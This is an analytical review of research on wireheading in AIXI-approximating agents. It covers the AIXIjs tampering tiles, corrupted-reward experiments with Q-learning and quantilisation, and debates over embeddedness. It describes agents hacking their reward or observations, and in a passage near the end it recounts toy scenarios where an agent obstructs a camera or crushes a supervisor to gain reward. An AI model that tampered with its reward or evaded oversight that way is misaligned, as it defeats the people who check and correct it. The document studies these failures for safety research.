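Most of the work took place at the third AI Safety Camp, in Avila, Spain. The bibliography site dblp lists the paper as a workshop poster, which may explain why the experimental part is so short.

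### Six places to interfere

Majha and colleagues use causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A can affect B. They took this approach from *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), which recommends drawing every part of the system that the agent could influence and asking how the agent might misuse each one. A green arrow runs from the agent's action to the state of the world, where the designer wants the action to have its effect. Red arrows run from the action to everything else it could change.

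In the simplest graph, the state of the world produces an observation and a reward. The agent can change the reward signal directly. It could also change the observation, but it would gain nothing because the reward does not depend on the observation here.

The next graph adds a human designer, who tries to express her preferences in a reward function R, which gives each state a reward. She also specifies an observation function O, which determines what the sensors report in each state. The agent can now replace R with a function that gives every state the maximum reward, but it still has no reason to change O.

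Majha and colleagues then make the set-up more realistic by having the reward depend on observations, since a real reward function has access only to sensor readings, not to the true state of the world. This gives the agent a reason to interfere with its observations. It can fix the observation signal at the most rewarding reading, or rewrite O so that every state produces that reading.

The last graph bases the reward on the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. If it loses points for believing there is dirt, closing its eyes doesn't help. But it could still edit the memory that stores its beliefs, or the routine that updates them.

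The table lists the six places. The examples for the reward signal, the reward function and the observation signal come from Everitt and Hutter, and the two for beliefs come from Majha and colleagues.

| Place | Example | When the agent gains | Tile in AIXIjs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | A program that manages a computer system raises the variable that holds its reward | Always | Yes |
| Reward function | An agent that receives software updates writes its own, with a rule that always gives the maximum | When the reward it will receive comes from that function | Yes |
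| Observation signal | A surveillance system short-circuits its cameras and sees no crime | When reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | A robot rewrites its camera software so that every room looks clean | When reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Belief | A cleaning robot writes into its memory that the room is tidy | When reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Belief update | The robot treats everything it sees as evidence that the room is tidy | When reward depends on beliefs | No |

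Whether an agent gains by changing its reward function also depends on how it plans. Everitt and Hutter compare two totals that an agent could maximise:

$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \gamma^k R_t(h_k)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, r_k is the reward received at step k, h_k is the imagined history up to that step, and R_t is the agent's current reward function. An agent that maximises the total on the left gains from anything that raises its later rewards, including a new reward function. An agent that maximises the total on the right scores every imagined future with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function. It can still gain by falsifying its observations, because R_t takes them as input. AIXI and the planner in AIXIjs both use the total on the left, so the prediction about the reward-function tile applies to them but not to every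 agent that has a reward function.

Majha and colleagues are unsure whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule would have any room to manipulate them. Such an agent can never expect an observation it hasn't tampered with to shift its belief in a particular direction. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a room is tidy, and its reward equals that probability. If it looks, its belief will go to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected reward is still 0.5. But if the robot can write to its own memory, it can set the belief to 1 and collect the full reward, even if it updates perfectly on what it observes.

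### What the tiles did and how the agents responded

The experiments used square boards from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, with the usual walls, penalties and dispensers. Majha and colleagues write that the agent knows the position of every cell except the dispenser from the start. This supports the conclusion that Aslanides's agent knew where the blue tile was, although they do not separately say that the agent knows what the tile does.

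| What the tile changes | Effect after a visit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward is the largest feasible number | The demonstration reproduces the theoretical expectation |
| Reward function | Every state gives the maximum reward | The agent "chooses to wirehead" |
| Observation signal | The agent appears to be surrounded by dispensers that always pay, wherever it goes | The agent "ends up wireheading" |
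| Observation function | Every tile looks as if it contains such a dispenser | Introduced with "similarly", with no separate statement of what the agent did |

The reward-signal tile is Aslanides's original. Only agents with a long enough planning horizon wireheaded consistently. Majha and colleagues compare one run on a board without a tampering tile with one run on a board with the reward-signal tile, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. They make no such comparison for the other three tiles.

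The paper does not report how many times each agent was run, how often it reached the tile, or which board sizes were used with which tile. Board size should matter a great deal. Within Aslanides's usual horizon of six steps, an agent in the middle of an open 7 × 7 board could reach every tile, but on a 20 × 20 board it could reach at most 85 of the 400. An agent that almost always wireheaded on the small board might rarely do so on the large one, and the published results would not show the difference.

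### Whether the tiles test different predictions

The planner compares possible futures only by their rewards. If two tiles both lead to the maximum reward on every later step, the planner assigns them the same value, even if they change different parts of the environment.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish reward-signal tampering from reward-function tampering by how long the effect lasts. Changing the signal affects only the current reward, while changing the function can affect all later ones. But in AIXIjs, one visit to the reward-signal tile changes the signal permanently, so if it gives the same maximum reward as the reward-function tile, the agent should treat the two tiles the same way. A signal tile that raised the reward only while the agent stood on it would be a better test, because the agent would have to stay there, whereas it could leave the function tile after visiting it.

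In the standard AIXIjs gridworld, the four observation bits show only adjacent walls and do not affect the reward, so an observation tile that falsified only these bits would gain the agent nothing. Majha and colleagues must therefore have changed how the program generates observations or rewards, but they do not describe the change. It is unclear whether the new program calculates the reward from what the agent sees, or whether the tile simply gives a high reward and displays gold on the screen.

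The agent's best choice also depends on the size of the reward. Majha and colleagues write that the agent observes "deterministic reward dispensers", which might give the ordinary 100 points per step rather than the enormous number the original tile gives. If so, an agent that had not yet found a real dispenser should still go to the tile. On a board with 70 open tiles, six steps of searching are worth about 13 points on average, while reaching the tile on the sixth step is worth at least 95. An agent already on a dispenser would have much less to gain and should stay there unless the tile was very close. Majha and colleagues do not say which situation their agents were in.

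The causal graphs also predict that an agent has no reason to tamper with its observations if its reward doesn't depend on them. Majha and colleagues report no test of this, although it would have been the most informative experiment. In theory all four tiles should attract the agent, so each reported success is an agent going to a blue tile. An agent that went there while looking for the dispenser would look much the same in a picture. On an ordinary AIXIjs board, reward depends on the agent's true position, so an observation tile should not attract the agent. The agent already knows the layout of the maze, so false readings of the walls would not reduce its reward either. It should step on the tile about as often as on an ordinary tile in the same place, which an experimenter could check by counting visits over many runs.

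Majha and colleagues also did not build a tile for beliefs or belief updates. In AIXIjs, the agent's program stores its beliefs, so a belief tile would have to let an event on the board overwrite part of that program's memory. The planner would then need to predict how the agent would act with its new beliefs, which ρUCT cannot do unless a programmer adds that ability. All the tiles they used can work in an environment that is completely separate from the agent, while the cases they left out require the agent to be embedded in its environment.

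### The definitions applied to the demonstration

Majha and colleagues define a dualistic agent as one whose actions directly affect only the state of the world and no other node in the causal graph. Any other agent is partially embedded. For an environment q, they write Π_D(q) for the set of policies of the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) for that of the partially embedded agent. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. They call an environment "non-simple" if neither set is the same as the set of all possible policies. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

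$$\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$$

in every non-simple environment, and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common in any such environment. The idea is that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead and a strongly vulnerable one always does. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear how to tell them apart reliably.

The 2019 paper gives AIXI as an example of a dualistic agent, because AIXI cannot influence the observation, reward or belief nodes. But the paper's simplest graph shows a "partially embedded AIXI" whose action does influence the reward. The agent follows the same formula in both cases, and only the graph differs.

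The blue tile shows why this is a problem. According to Majha and colleagues, it replaces the environment's routine for generating percepts. If the graph gives that routine its own node, the agent's action affects something other than the state, so the agent is partially embedded. But a programmer could get exactly the same behaviour by leaving the routine alone and adding one bit to the state of the board to record whether the agent has visited the tile. The routine would give the maximum reward if the bit was set. The action would then affect only the state, so the agent would be dualistic. Majha and colleagues hold that an agent which acts only on the state does not wirehead, so their definitions would classify only the first version of the program as wireheading, even though every move and every percept is the same in both.

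Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the state covers whatever the other nodes leave out, and that the modeller has to decide where the boundary lies. Majha and colleagues make a similar point about the boundary between state and observation. This freedom matters little when a graph is only a guide to what might go wrong, but here the answer depends on the modeller's choice.

The sets of policies are also ambiguous. The agent has the same five actions and receives the same percepts however one draws the graph, so the same policies are available to it. If Π_D and Π_P contain the available policies, both equal the set of all policies. The board is then not a non-simple environment, and the definition does not apply to it. The paper's abstract suggests another reading, in which a vulnerable agent chooses to behave differently from a dualistic agent. This reading fits the demonstration better,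 since the agent walks to the blue tile when it would otherwise have looked for the dispenser. But the definition requires a difference in every non-simple environment, which no collection of test boards could establish.

Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may include some desirable behaviour, such as an agent correcting a mistake in its reward function. They find such a correction hard to imagine without a human involved, and think an agent is more likely to improve its own observation function. Allowing such corrections makes the agent less predictable, but forbidding them limits how much it can improve.

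Majha and colleagues also conjecture that every misalignment between an agent's goals and its designer's is either wireheading or specification gaming, which means exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function. Their example of specification gaming is a boat-racing agent that circled one spot to collect points and never finished the race. One of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases does not seem to fit either category. In it, a system that is improving itself accidentally changes its reward function in a subtle but harmful way. The system did not exploit a flaw in the original function or make the change to get more reward. The conjecture holds only if wireheading includes accidents, but Majha and colleagues describe wireheading as corruption of the agent's internal structure "in order to achieve maximal reward".

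Other definitions of embedding are much stricter. Ring and Orseau make the agent's code part of an environment that can read and rewrite it. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment can modify the agent, and it also computes the agent and limits it in time and space. The AIXIjs agent meets none of these conditions, so by this standard it is as dualistic as AIXI. It runs outside the simulated board, no tile can change its code, and the board stays unchanged while the planner runs its simulations.

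The demonstration still has some value as an example of wireheading. A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, classes "setting the reward register" as a problem that arises only for embedded agents, and treats reinforcement learning as the prototype of a non-embedded method. But the blue tile has much the same effect as setting that register, and it works on an agent that is not strictly embedded. Embedding is essential only when the target of tampering is inside the agent, such as its beliefs, memory or planner.

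### Can AIXI represent a change to itself?

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways in which an agent might evaluate a policy π:

$$V_{\text{aware}}=\mathbb{E}\big[u\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_t=\pi)\big]\qquad V_{\text{unaware}}=\mathbb{E}\big[u\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_{t:\infty}=\pi)\big]$$

In both, u is the agent's total discounted reward. The "aware" agent predicts what will happen if it adopts π now, taking into account that something may later change its policy. The "unaware" agent assumes that it will follow π forever.

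Suppose a tile gives 10 points once and replaces the agent's program with one that never earns anything. If the agent avoids the tile, it earns 1 point per step, or 20 points over a 20-step horizon without discounting. The unaware agent values the tile at 10 + 19 = 29 points because it assumes it will keep earning 1 point per step afterwards, so it prefers the tile. The aware agent expects only 10 points from the tile and avoids it.

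AIXI's formula resembles the unaware version. It takes a maximum at every future step, which amounts to assuming that the agent will still be there to choose the best action. Critics argue that AIXI therefore cannot understand that damage to its processor would stop it from thinking. They illustrate the problem with AIXItl, a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers and that a sufficiently large computer could run.

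Suppose a robot runs AIXItl in its own memory and carries cargo worth $1. Another robot has cargo worth $100 and will trade only if it can inspect the first robot's memory and find a short program that is certain to hand over the $1 cargo on the next turn. A few fixed instructions written for this game would win every time, but AIXItl never can, however long it trains, because it controls only the robot's output and the rest of the memory continues to run AIXItl.

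Waste heat could cause similar trouble. In another game, both players get 2 points if they cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting its partner, but only after a long calculation that heats its processor. If the partner detects the heat, it defects, and both get 1. A sensible player would avoid the calculation, but AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every move and cannot choose to stop.

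Defenders reply that the robot's designer could let AIXItl output whole programs, run each one, and then restore AIXItl from a backup. The critics accept that something like this might work, but point out that nobody has shown the proofs about AIXItl would still hold for the altered system.

A more fundamental reply is that AIXI does not need to recognise itself. Its hypotheses include worlds in which, after a certain event, its outputs no longer have any effect and some other program controls the robot. An AIXI that believed such a hypothesis would avoid the event if it expected less reward afterwards, just as it would avoid a trap. In the destructive tile example, it would make the same choice as the aware agent without being aware in Everitt and Hutter's sense. But it must believe the hypothesis before the event happens, because if the damage is permanent, it may never get a chance to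 learn from it. This difficulty is serious, but it applies to any learner that can make irreversible mistakes, including a person.

Both critics and defenders have accepted that an AIXI running on a physical machine would interfere with its own input channel, for example by using radiation to flip bits in it. They disagree about whether it would do anything to protect its processor. The four kinds of tampering in the AIXIjs experiments all act on the agent's input, so there is little disagreement about them. None of the tiles tests the disputed question, which concerns the agent's internal parts.

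Even if the defenders are right, AIXI would still wirehead. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that maximises incoming reward and knows it could be changed will try to preserve that goal but not its reward function.

### Recent formal work

Until recently, this argument had little mathematics behind it. In a short forum post, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth (2025) writes that he looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and did not find one. The paper of the same name (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) investigates a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict both its percepts and its actions, as if the same laws generated both. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as coming from outside.

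Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, the blue tile gives a reward and an agent like itself steps on it 90% of the time; in the second, the tile gives no reward and such an agent steps on it 10% of the time. When joint AIXI considers stepping on the tile, it counts that step as evidence for the first hypothesis and puts the chance of a reward at 90%, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave it at 50%.

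Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment, in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, its predictor never reliably assigns a high probability to the next percept being a copy. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses it. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the result does not show that it would fail in practice.

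The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show, more encouragingly, that if one rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns any computable deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. This would cover a gridworld whose dispenser always gives a reward, but not Aslanides's, whose dispenser gives one with probability 3/4. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though they leave the question open.

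They are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, an earlier proposal that gives both the agent and its possible environments access to a "reflective oracle". This puts the agent at the same level of computability as the environments it considers, so it can consider worlds containing agents like itself. An algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI more accurately the longer the algorithm runs. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and it is not clear how it would reason about improving itself. Self-AIXI, the agent that learns to predict its own actions, makes a more restrictive assumption. Its initial beliefs treat the agent and the environment as independent, so it has no obvious way to represent a tile that changes its program.

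Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the separation between agent and environment. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy as well as its surroundings. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues use this mainly to study cooperation. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Since these hypotheses also predict the agent's future behaviour, they could in principle describe a tile that rewrites the agent's beliefs or planner.

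## Knowledge-seeking and trial-and-error agents in the same gridworlds

In the AIXIjs wireheading experiments, the agent maximises reward and almost certainly has the tampering tile in its model from the start. AIXIjs also runs agents that seek information instead of reward, and agents that learn by trial and error without a model. Experiments with these agents help show how much the wireheading result depends on the agent's objective and on how it learns.

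### Three ways to value information

Aslanides built three knowledge-seeking agents: Square, Shannon and Kullback-Leibler. They have the same kind of beliefs and the same planner as AIξ, but each replaces the reward with a utility that it calculates from the percept e:

$$u_{\text{Square}}=-\xi(e)\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e)\qquad u_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w\mid e)$$

Here ξ(e) is the probability that the agent's mixture gave to the percept, and w is the agent's beliefs about which environment is real. Ent(w), the entropy of those beliefs, measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the agent is sure of one hypothesis and about 6.1 if it divides its belief equally among 70. The Square and Shannon agents therefore score well when they see something improbable, while the Kullback-Leibler agent scores well when a percept makes it more certain about its environment.

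A percept can be improbable because the agent does not know which environment it is in, or because the environment is random. The Square and Shannon agents cannot tell these cases apart, since ξ(e) combines them. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, where any surprise must come from the agent's ignorance. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that a Shannon-type agent eventually performs as well as possible in every deterministic computable environment, but that noise distracts it in random ones.

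### The noise tile

To demonstrate this weakness, Aslanides put a noise tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produces random percepts from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring.

The table shows the expected utility of one step in different places, assuming a noise tile with 16 equally likely percepts and a board with 70 possible dispenser locations. These figures come from the formulas, not the experiment.

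| Agent's position | Square | Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise tile | −0.06 | 4 bits | 0 |
| First untried tile | −0.98 | 0.09 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Dispenser, after the agent has identified it | −0.63 | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Tile that the agent knows is empty | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The noise tile is by far the best place for the Square and Shannon agents, and it never becomes less attractive, because each random percept is as hard to predict as the last. These agents therefore stayed to watch the noise and did not explore. The tile is worthless to the Kullback-Leibler agent because random percepts carry no information about where the dispenser is, so this agent explored the maze normally.

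The agent's attraction to the noise tile is a specification error rather than wireheading, because the tile does not change the agent's sensors or its utility function. The designer wanted the agent to gain knowledge but rewarded it for unpredictable percepts. The Kullback-Leibler agent shows that a better definition of the utility function can fix the problem.

### Exploration without the noise tile

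Aslanides also ran the three agents on his ordinary 10 × 10 gridworld, which has a dispenser but no noise tile. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation of 50 runs. It has one column for the standard model, a list of possible dispenser locations, and one for the factorized model, which learns about each tile separately.

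| Agent | List of dispenser locations | Factorized model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the standard model, an agent learns everything there is to know as soon as it finds the dispenser. The Kullback-Leibler agent then wanders at random and visits a few more tiles. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only noise remaining in the gridworld. How much an agent explores therefore depends largely on how soon it happens to find the dispenser, so exploration varies widely between runs.

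With the factorized model, the Kullback-Leibler agent still has a reason to explore after it finds the dispenser. It had visited over 90% of the tiles after 100 steps.

The Shannon agent did much worse than the Square agent with this model. Aslanides suspects that the cause is the scaling problem an unlimited utility creates for the planner. He set the limit at 1,000 bits, so a typical utility of less than one bit hardly affects the search. His explanation is plausible, but he reports no test with other limits, and the two agents performed almost identically with the standard model, where the same limit should also have handicapped the Shannon agent.

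### Would a knowledge-seeking agent visit the blue tile?

Aslanides describes the self-modification demonstration only for AIξ, and nobody appears to have published a run in which a knowledge-seeking agent had access to that tile. The test would be easy to set up because the program's example code creates the environment and the agent separately and then connects them.

The formulas suggest that all three agents would usually avoid the blue tile. After a visit, the reward is the same everywhere, so the agent can no longer use it to find the dispenser. With the standard model, a Kullback-Leibler agent that went there first would learn only whether the dispenser was on that square. It would gain about 0.11 bits and lose the chance to gain the other 6, so it should explore first. Once it had found the dispenser, it would have nothing more to learn and so no reason to visit or avoid the tile.

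The Square and Shannon agents would lose even more. Every percept after the visit would be completely predictable, which would give them their lowest possible utility forever. They would also lose the dispenser's noise, which would otherwise give them utility indefinitely.

This agrees with Ring and Orseau's argument that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent would not use the delusion box consistently. However, an agent that plans only six steps ahead would not account for most of the loss. If the Kullback-Leibler agent had almost ruled out every other tile within reach, the 0.11 bits from the blue tile could be its best immediate gain, and it might take them.

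The blue tile attracts an agent that maximises reward but should repel one that seeks knowledge, even if both have the same model and planner. However, a knowledge-seeking agent has no incentive to do the designer's task either, except where the task involves learning.

### The reward-seeking agent that collected less reward

On the ordinary gridworld, the dispenser is the only source of both reward and noise. The Square and Shannon agents therefore collect a lot of reward without valuing it. When Aslanides compared them with AIξ, both earned more reward on average than AIξ, which is designed to maximise it. All three agents had the same starting beliefs, discount, planning horizon (m = 6) and sample budget (κ = 600).

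Aslanides had expected AIξ to do at least as well as any other Bayesian agent with the same model class and starting beliefs. He offers two hypotheses but holds neither firmly:

- **The planner finds noise more easily than reward.** He considers this implausible because he got a similar result when he gave AIξ 2,000 simulations per move.
- **The tree search has a bug that affects only reward-seeking agents.** He considers this implausible too, because the program is modular and the agents differ by one line of code.

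He leaves the question open. The result is less paradoxical than he suggests, because AIξ is guaranteed to be the best agent for its beliefs only if it plans exactly, and an agent that samples 600 futures of six steps each does not plan exactly.

Noise should also be easier to find than a dispenser. On a board with 70 possible dispenser locations, a simulated visit to an untried tile gives a reward of 100 only about once in 93 attempts. Otherwise it gives −1, the same as an empty tile, so AIξ relies on a few lucky simulations to see that the tile is worth trying. The Square and Shannon agents get slightly higher utility from an untried tile even when the simulation produces no reward, because they were not certain of that outcome.

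Comparing the average benefit of an untried tile with its random variation gives a rough estimate of this advantage. By that estimate, AIξ would need about four times as many simulations as the Square agent, and about one and a half times as many as the Shannon agent, to recognise untried tiles equally well. Aslanides gave it more than three times as many in the second test, which should have been enough to match at least the Shannon agent. The advantage is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and a bug remains possible.

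Such a bug could affect the wireheading demonstration, which also used AIξ. But it is unlikely to explain the demonstration's main result, because a planner that was bad at finding reward would be less likely to reach the blue tile. The same planner worked well for AIμ in the gridworld and the chain world, given suitable settings, so any bug probably appears only when a reward-seeking agent plans with several hypotheses at once.

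The anomaly is a bigger problem for negative results and measurements. If AIξ missed a tampering tile, or reached it in only some runs, the cause might be a fault in the program. Anyone who wants to measure how often AIξ wireheads should first find out why it earned less reward than the Square and Shannon agents.

### A tile with a false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used AIXIjs to test agents that learn by trial and error. Each board had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1 and walking into a wall gave 0.

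The corrupt tile affects the reward only while the agent is on it, whereas one visit to Aslanides's blue tile changes every later reward. The corrupt tile is therefore a better test of preference, because the agent can leave it and then choose whether to return.

Two of the agents used Q-learning, a standard method that does not try to approximate AIXI. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a score for each action in each position. After every move, it adjusts the score of the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted score of the best action in its new position. In this experiment, the ordinary version took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest score. The softmax version always chose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

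The third type of agent uses quantilisation, a method designed not to always choose the highest observed reward. It moves at random until it has visited every tile, then lists the tiles whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. It picks one of these tiles at random, goes there and stays.

Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times on each board, for a million steps per run. The table gives the average reward per step.

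| Agent | Observed reward, all boards | True reward, one goal tile | True reward, two goal tiles | True reward, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.66–0.67 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

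Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. On two of the three boards, its true reward was about what it would earn by leaving that tile only when a random action moved it off. It would look highly successful if judged by observed reward alone. Softmax Q-learning also spent most of its time on the corrupt tile, but its random choices took it elsewhere more often.

### Learning about the tile by standing on it

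None of these agents knew about the corrupt tile in advance. A Q-learning agent has no model in which to simulate a visit, so it cannot prefer the tile until it has visited it and received the reward. Its scores for neighbouring positions then rise as it passes through them again, and the increase gradually spreads across the grid. Aslanides's planner, by contrast, turned towards the blue tile from several steps away without having visited it.

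Unlike the demonstrations with AIξ, the experiment therefore shows agents that discover a false reward for themselves and then keep returning to it. But they find it by accident, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent can work out from indirect clues that its reward is open to tampering, as theorists predict AIXI would.

The result also doesn't show that Q-learning will give up a good reward to make a long detour. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Everitt and colleagues used, staying on a goal tile is worth 9 and staying on the corrupt tile is worth 10, so an ideal reward maximiser already on a goal tile would leave only if the corrupt tile was at most two steps away. A Q-learning agent that had settled on a more distant goal tile would probably need a series of random actions to bring it within range, and it has plenty of chances for this in a million steps.

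Much shorter runs can give a very different result. In Aslanides's ordinary gridworld, a Q-learning agent that took 5% of its actions at random rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. That agent saw only the adjacent walls, so it confused places that looked alike. Everitt and colleagues' agents saw their exact coordinates on a board with only 25 positions and had 5,000 times as many steps. On Aslanides's board, a Q-learning agent might well miss the blue tile for the whole run, in which case the run would not show whether the agent would seek the tile's reward after finding it.

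### Why more experience does not correct the mistake

A Q-learning agent learns about a tile's reward only while standing on that tile. If the tile gives a false reading, the agent gets the same false reading on every visit. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with no information about how rewards might be corrupted cannot solve this problem. For any world, there is another in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption hides the difference. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so any policy does badly in at least one of them.

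The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a tile from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in another room whether the tile is really good. If at most q places give false information and the agent can check a tile's reward from more than 2q places, the majority must be right. With one corrupt place, three places are enough. A single place that the agent knows is reliable is also enough. A standard reinforcement learner has neither, because it can check each tile's reward only from the tile itself.

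### Choosing at random among good tiles

Quantilisation does not identify the corrupt tile, but it reduces the chance that the agent will end up there. It works best when corrupt tiles are rare and good ones are common. If the agent can stay wherever it likes, at most q of the |S| positions are corrupt, and high rewards are plentiful, Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold keeps its long-run loss of true reward per step to at most

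$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{q}{|S|}}\right)^2$$

compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. If one position in 1,000 is corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. The guarantee does not cover the boards in the experiment, where at most four of the 25 tiles had a high true reward.

A quantilising agent has to choose at random among positions rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted position with a reward of nearly 1, while 99 others lead to the same corrupt position with an observed reward of 1. An agent that picks a random action will nearly always reach the corrupt position. The quantilising agent counts each position once, so it has an even chance of picking the uncorrupted one.

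The three thresholds in the experiment should have made no difference. They all lie between the 0.1 reward of empty tiles and the 0.9 reward of goal tiles, so the list should always contain the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. A random choice from that list would give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are fairly close to these averages.

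With one goal tile, however, the agents with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 averaged only 0.133 and 0.049 over 100 runs, which is far too low to be bad luck. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles, but they do not explain why. The program may have differed from the definition in their paper, so the results for one goal tile are weak evidence about quantilisation.

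Everitt and colleagues also speculate that quantilisation could make wireheading less likely, because taking control of the reward may require a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. Quantilisation would not help with Aslanides's blue tile, because a quantilising agent has to visit every tile before it chooses. It would step on the blue tile during this search, and from then on every tile would appear to give the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's own actions can change how its rewards are corrupted.

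## What small demonstrations can and cannot establish

When an agent in a small simulated world walks to a tampering tile, the run could serve as evidence for any of four claims:

1. The program does what the theory says it should.
2. An agent of this kind can wirehead.
3. An agent of this kind wireheads a certain percentage of the time.
4. Systems that work differently will wirehead too.

The AIXIjs runs are fair evidence that the program follows the theory and good evidence that such an agent can wirehead. They give almost no information about how often such an agent wireheads, and claims about other systems need evidence from those systems.

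### A test of the program more than of the theory

Majha and colleagues present their runs as experimental verification of theoretical predictions about wireheading, and they know of only one earlier case, Aslanides's demonstration. This description is defensible because the theory covers an agent with unlimited computation, while the program samples a few hundred short futures before each move. Nobody could be sure from AIXI's formula alone that an agent with so much less computation would still wirehead.

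But it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory. By definition, a reward maximiser that knows of a route to a far larger reward takes it. If the agent ignored the tile, that would suggest a bug or a shallow search. Majha and colleagues did see agents miss the tile, and attributed this to limited computing power.

Checking the program is still useful, especially because AIξ unexpectedly earned less reward in AIXIjs than two agents that do not seek reward. If an agent reaches the tile, its search and its choice of action worked together at least once. But this check is weak, because the tile's reward is so large that many faulty planners would pass.

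A tile that gave 100 points per step would be a harder test. A six-step planner already on the dispenser should leave for such a tile only if the tile is at most two steps away, and a planner that misjudged the value of one option by 13% could make the wrong choice.

### From one run to a rate

A single run is enough to show that a behavior is possible. Aslanides's demonstration shows that an AIXI approximation with a small search budget can wirehead, at least when the agent's model already contains the tile.

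Estimating how often an agent wireheads takes many runs. If an agent reaches the tile in its only run, its true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty successes in 50 runs would put the rate above 94%, and no successes in 50 would put it below 6%. These figures assume that the experimenter reports every run. We can't estimate the rate from a picture that someone picked because it shows wireheading, and neither Aslanides nor Majha and colleagues say how many runs they made.

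Even a precise rate would apply only to one agent on one board with one set of planner settings. Moving the tile two steps further down a corridor can change its discovery from nearly certain to unlikely, so an experimenter could get almost any rate by rearranging the board. Rates are more useful for comparing runs that differ in only one respect, such as the agent's objective or its knowledge of the tile.

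### Harm without trial and error

Gwern's *AI Risk Demos* argues for demonstrations with planning agents, and a proof of possibility is enough for its argument. The essay begins with a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. An agent on a 5 × 7 board can earn a reward by pushing a block into a hole. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the game once one block is in. The agent can earn more by using one block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushing in several others. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, learned to do this after perhaps 100,000 trials.

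Gwern thinks this demonstration could wrongly suggest that any AI would have to try a harmful strategy so many times that someone would notice and shut it down. A planner can find the strategy in simulation and carry it out on its first attempt, so watching its past behaviour is not enough to catch it in advance.

A better model of the world can also make a planner dangerous. In another version of the problem, a human supervisor ends the game after one block, but the agent can crush the supervisor and then push in all the blocks. If the agent's model leaves out the supervisor's power to end the game, its best plan is to push in one block as fast as possible, which looks safe and useful. Once the model includes that power, the best plan is to crush the supervisor first.

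Aslanides's agent fits this pattern, since it headed for a tile it had never visited. But Gwern suggests using the gridworld program itself as the planner's model, which gives the agent accurate knowledge without any learning. The demonstration shows that harm does not always require earlier attempts, but an agent that had to learn its model might still need some experience of the harmful action or similar ones.

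### Did the designer put the result in?

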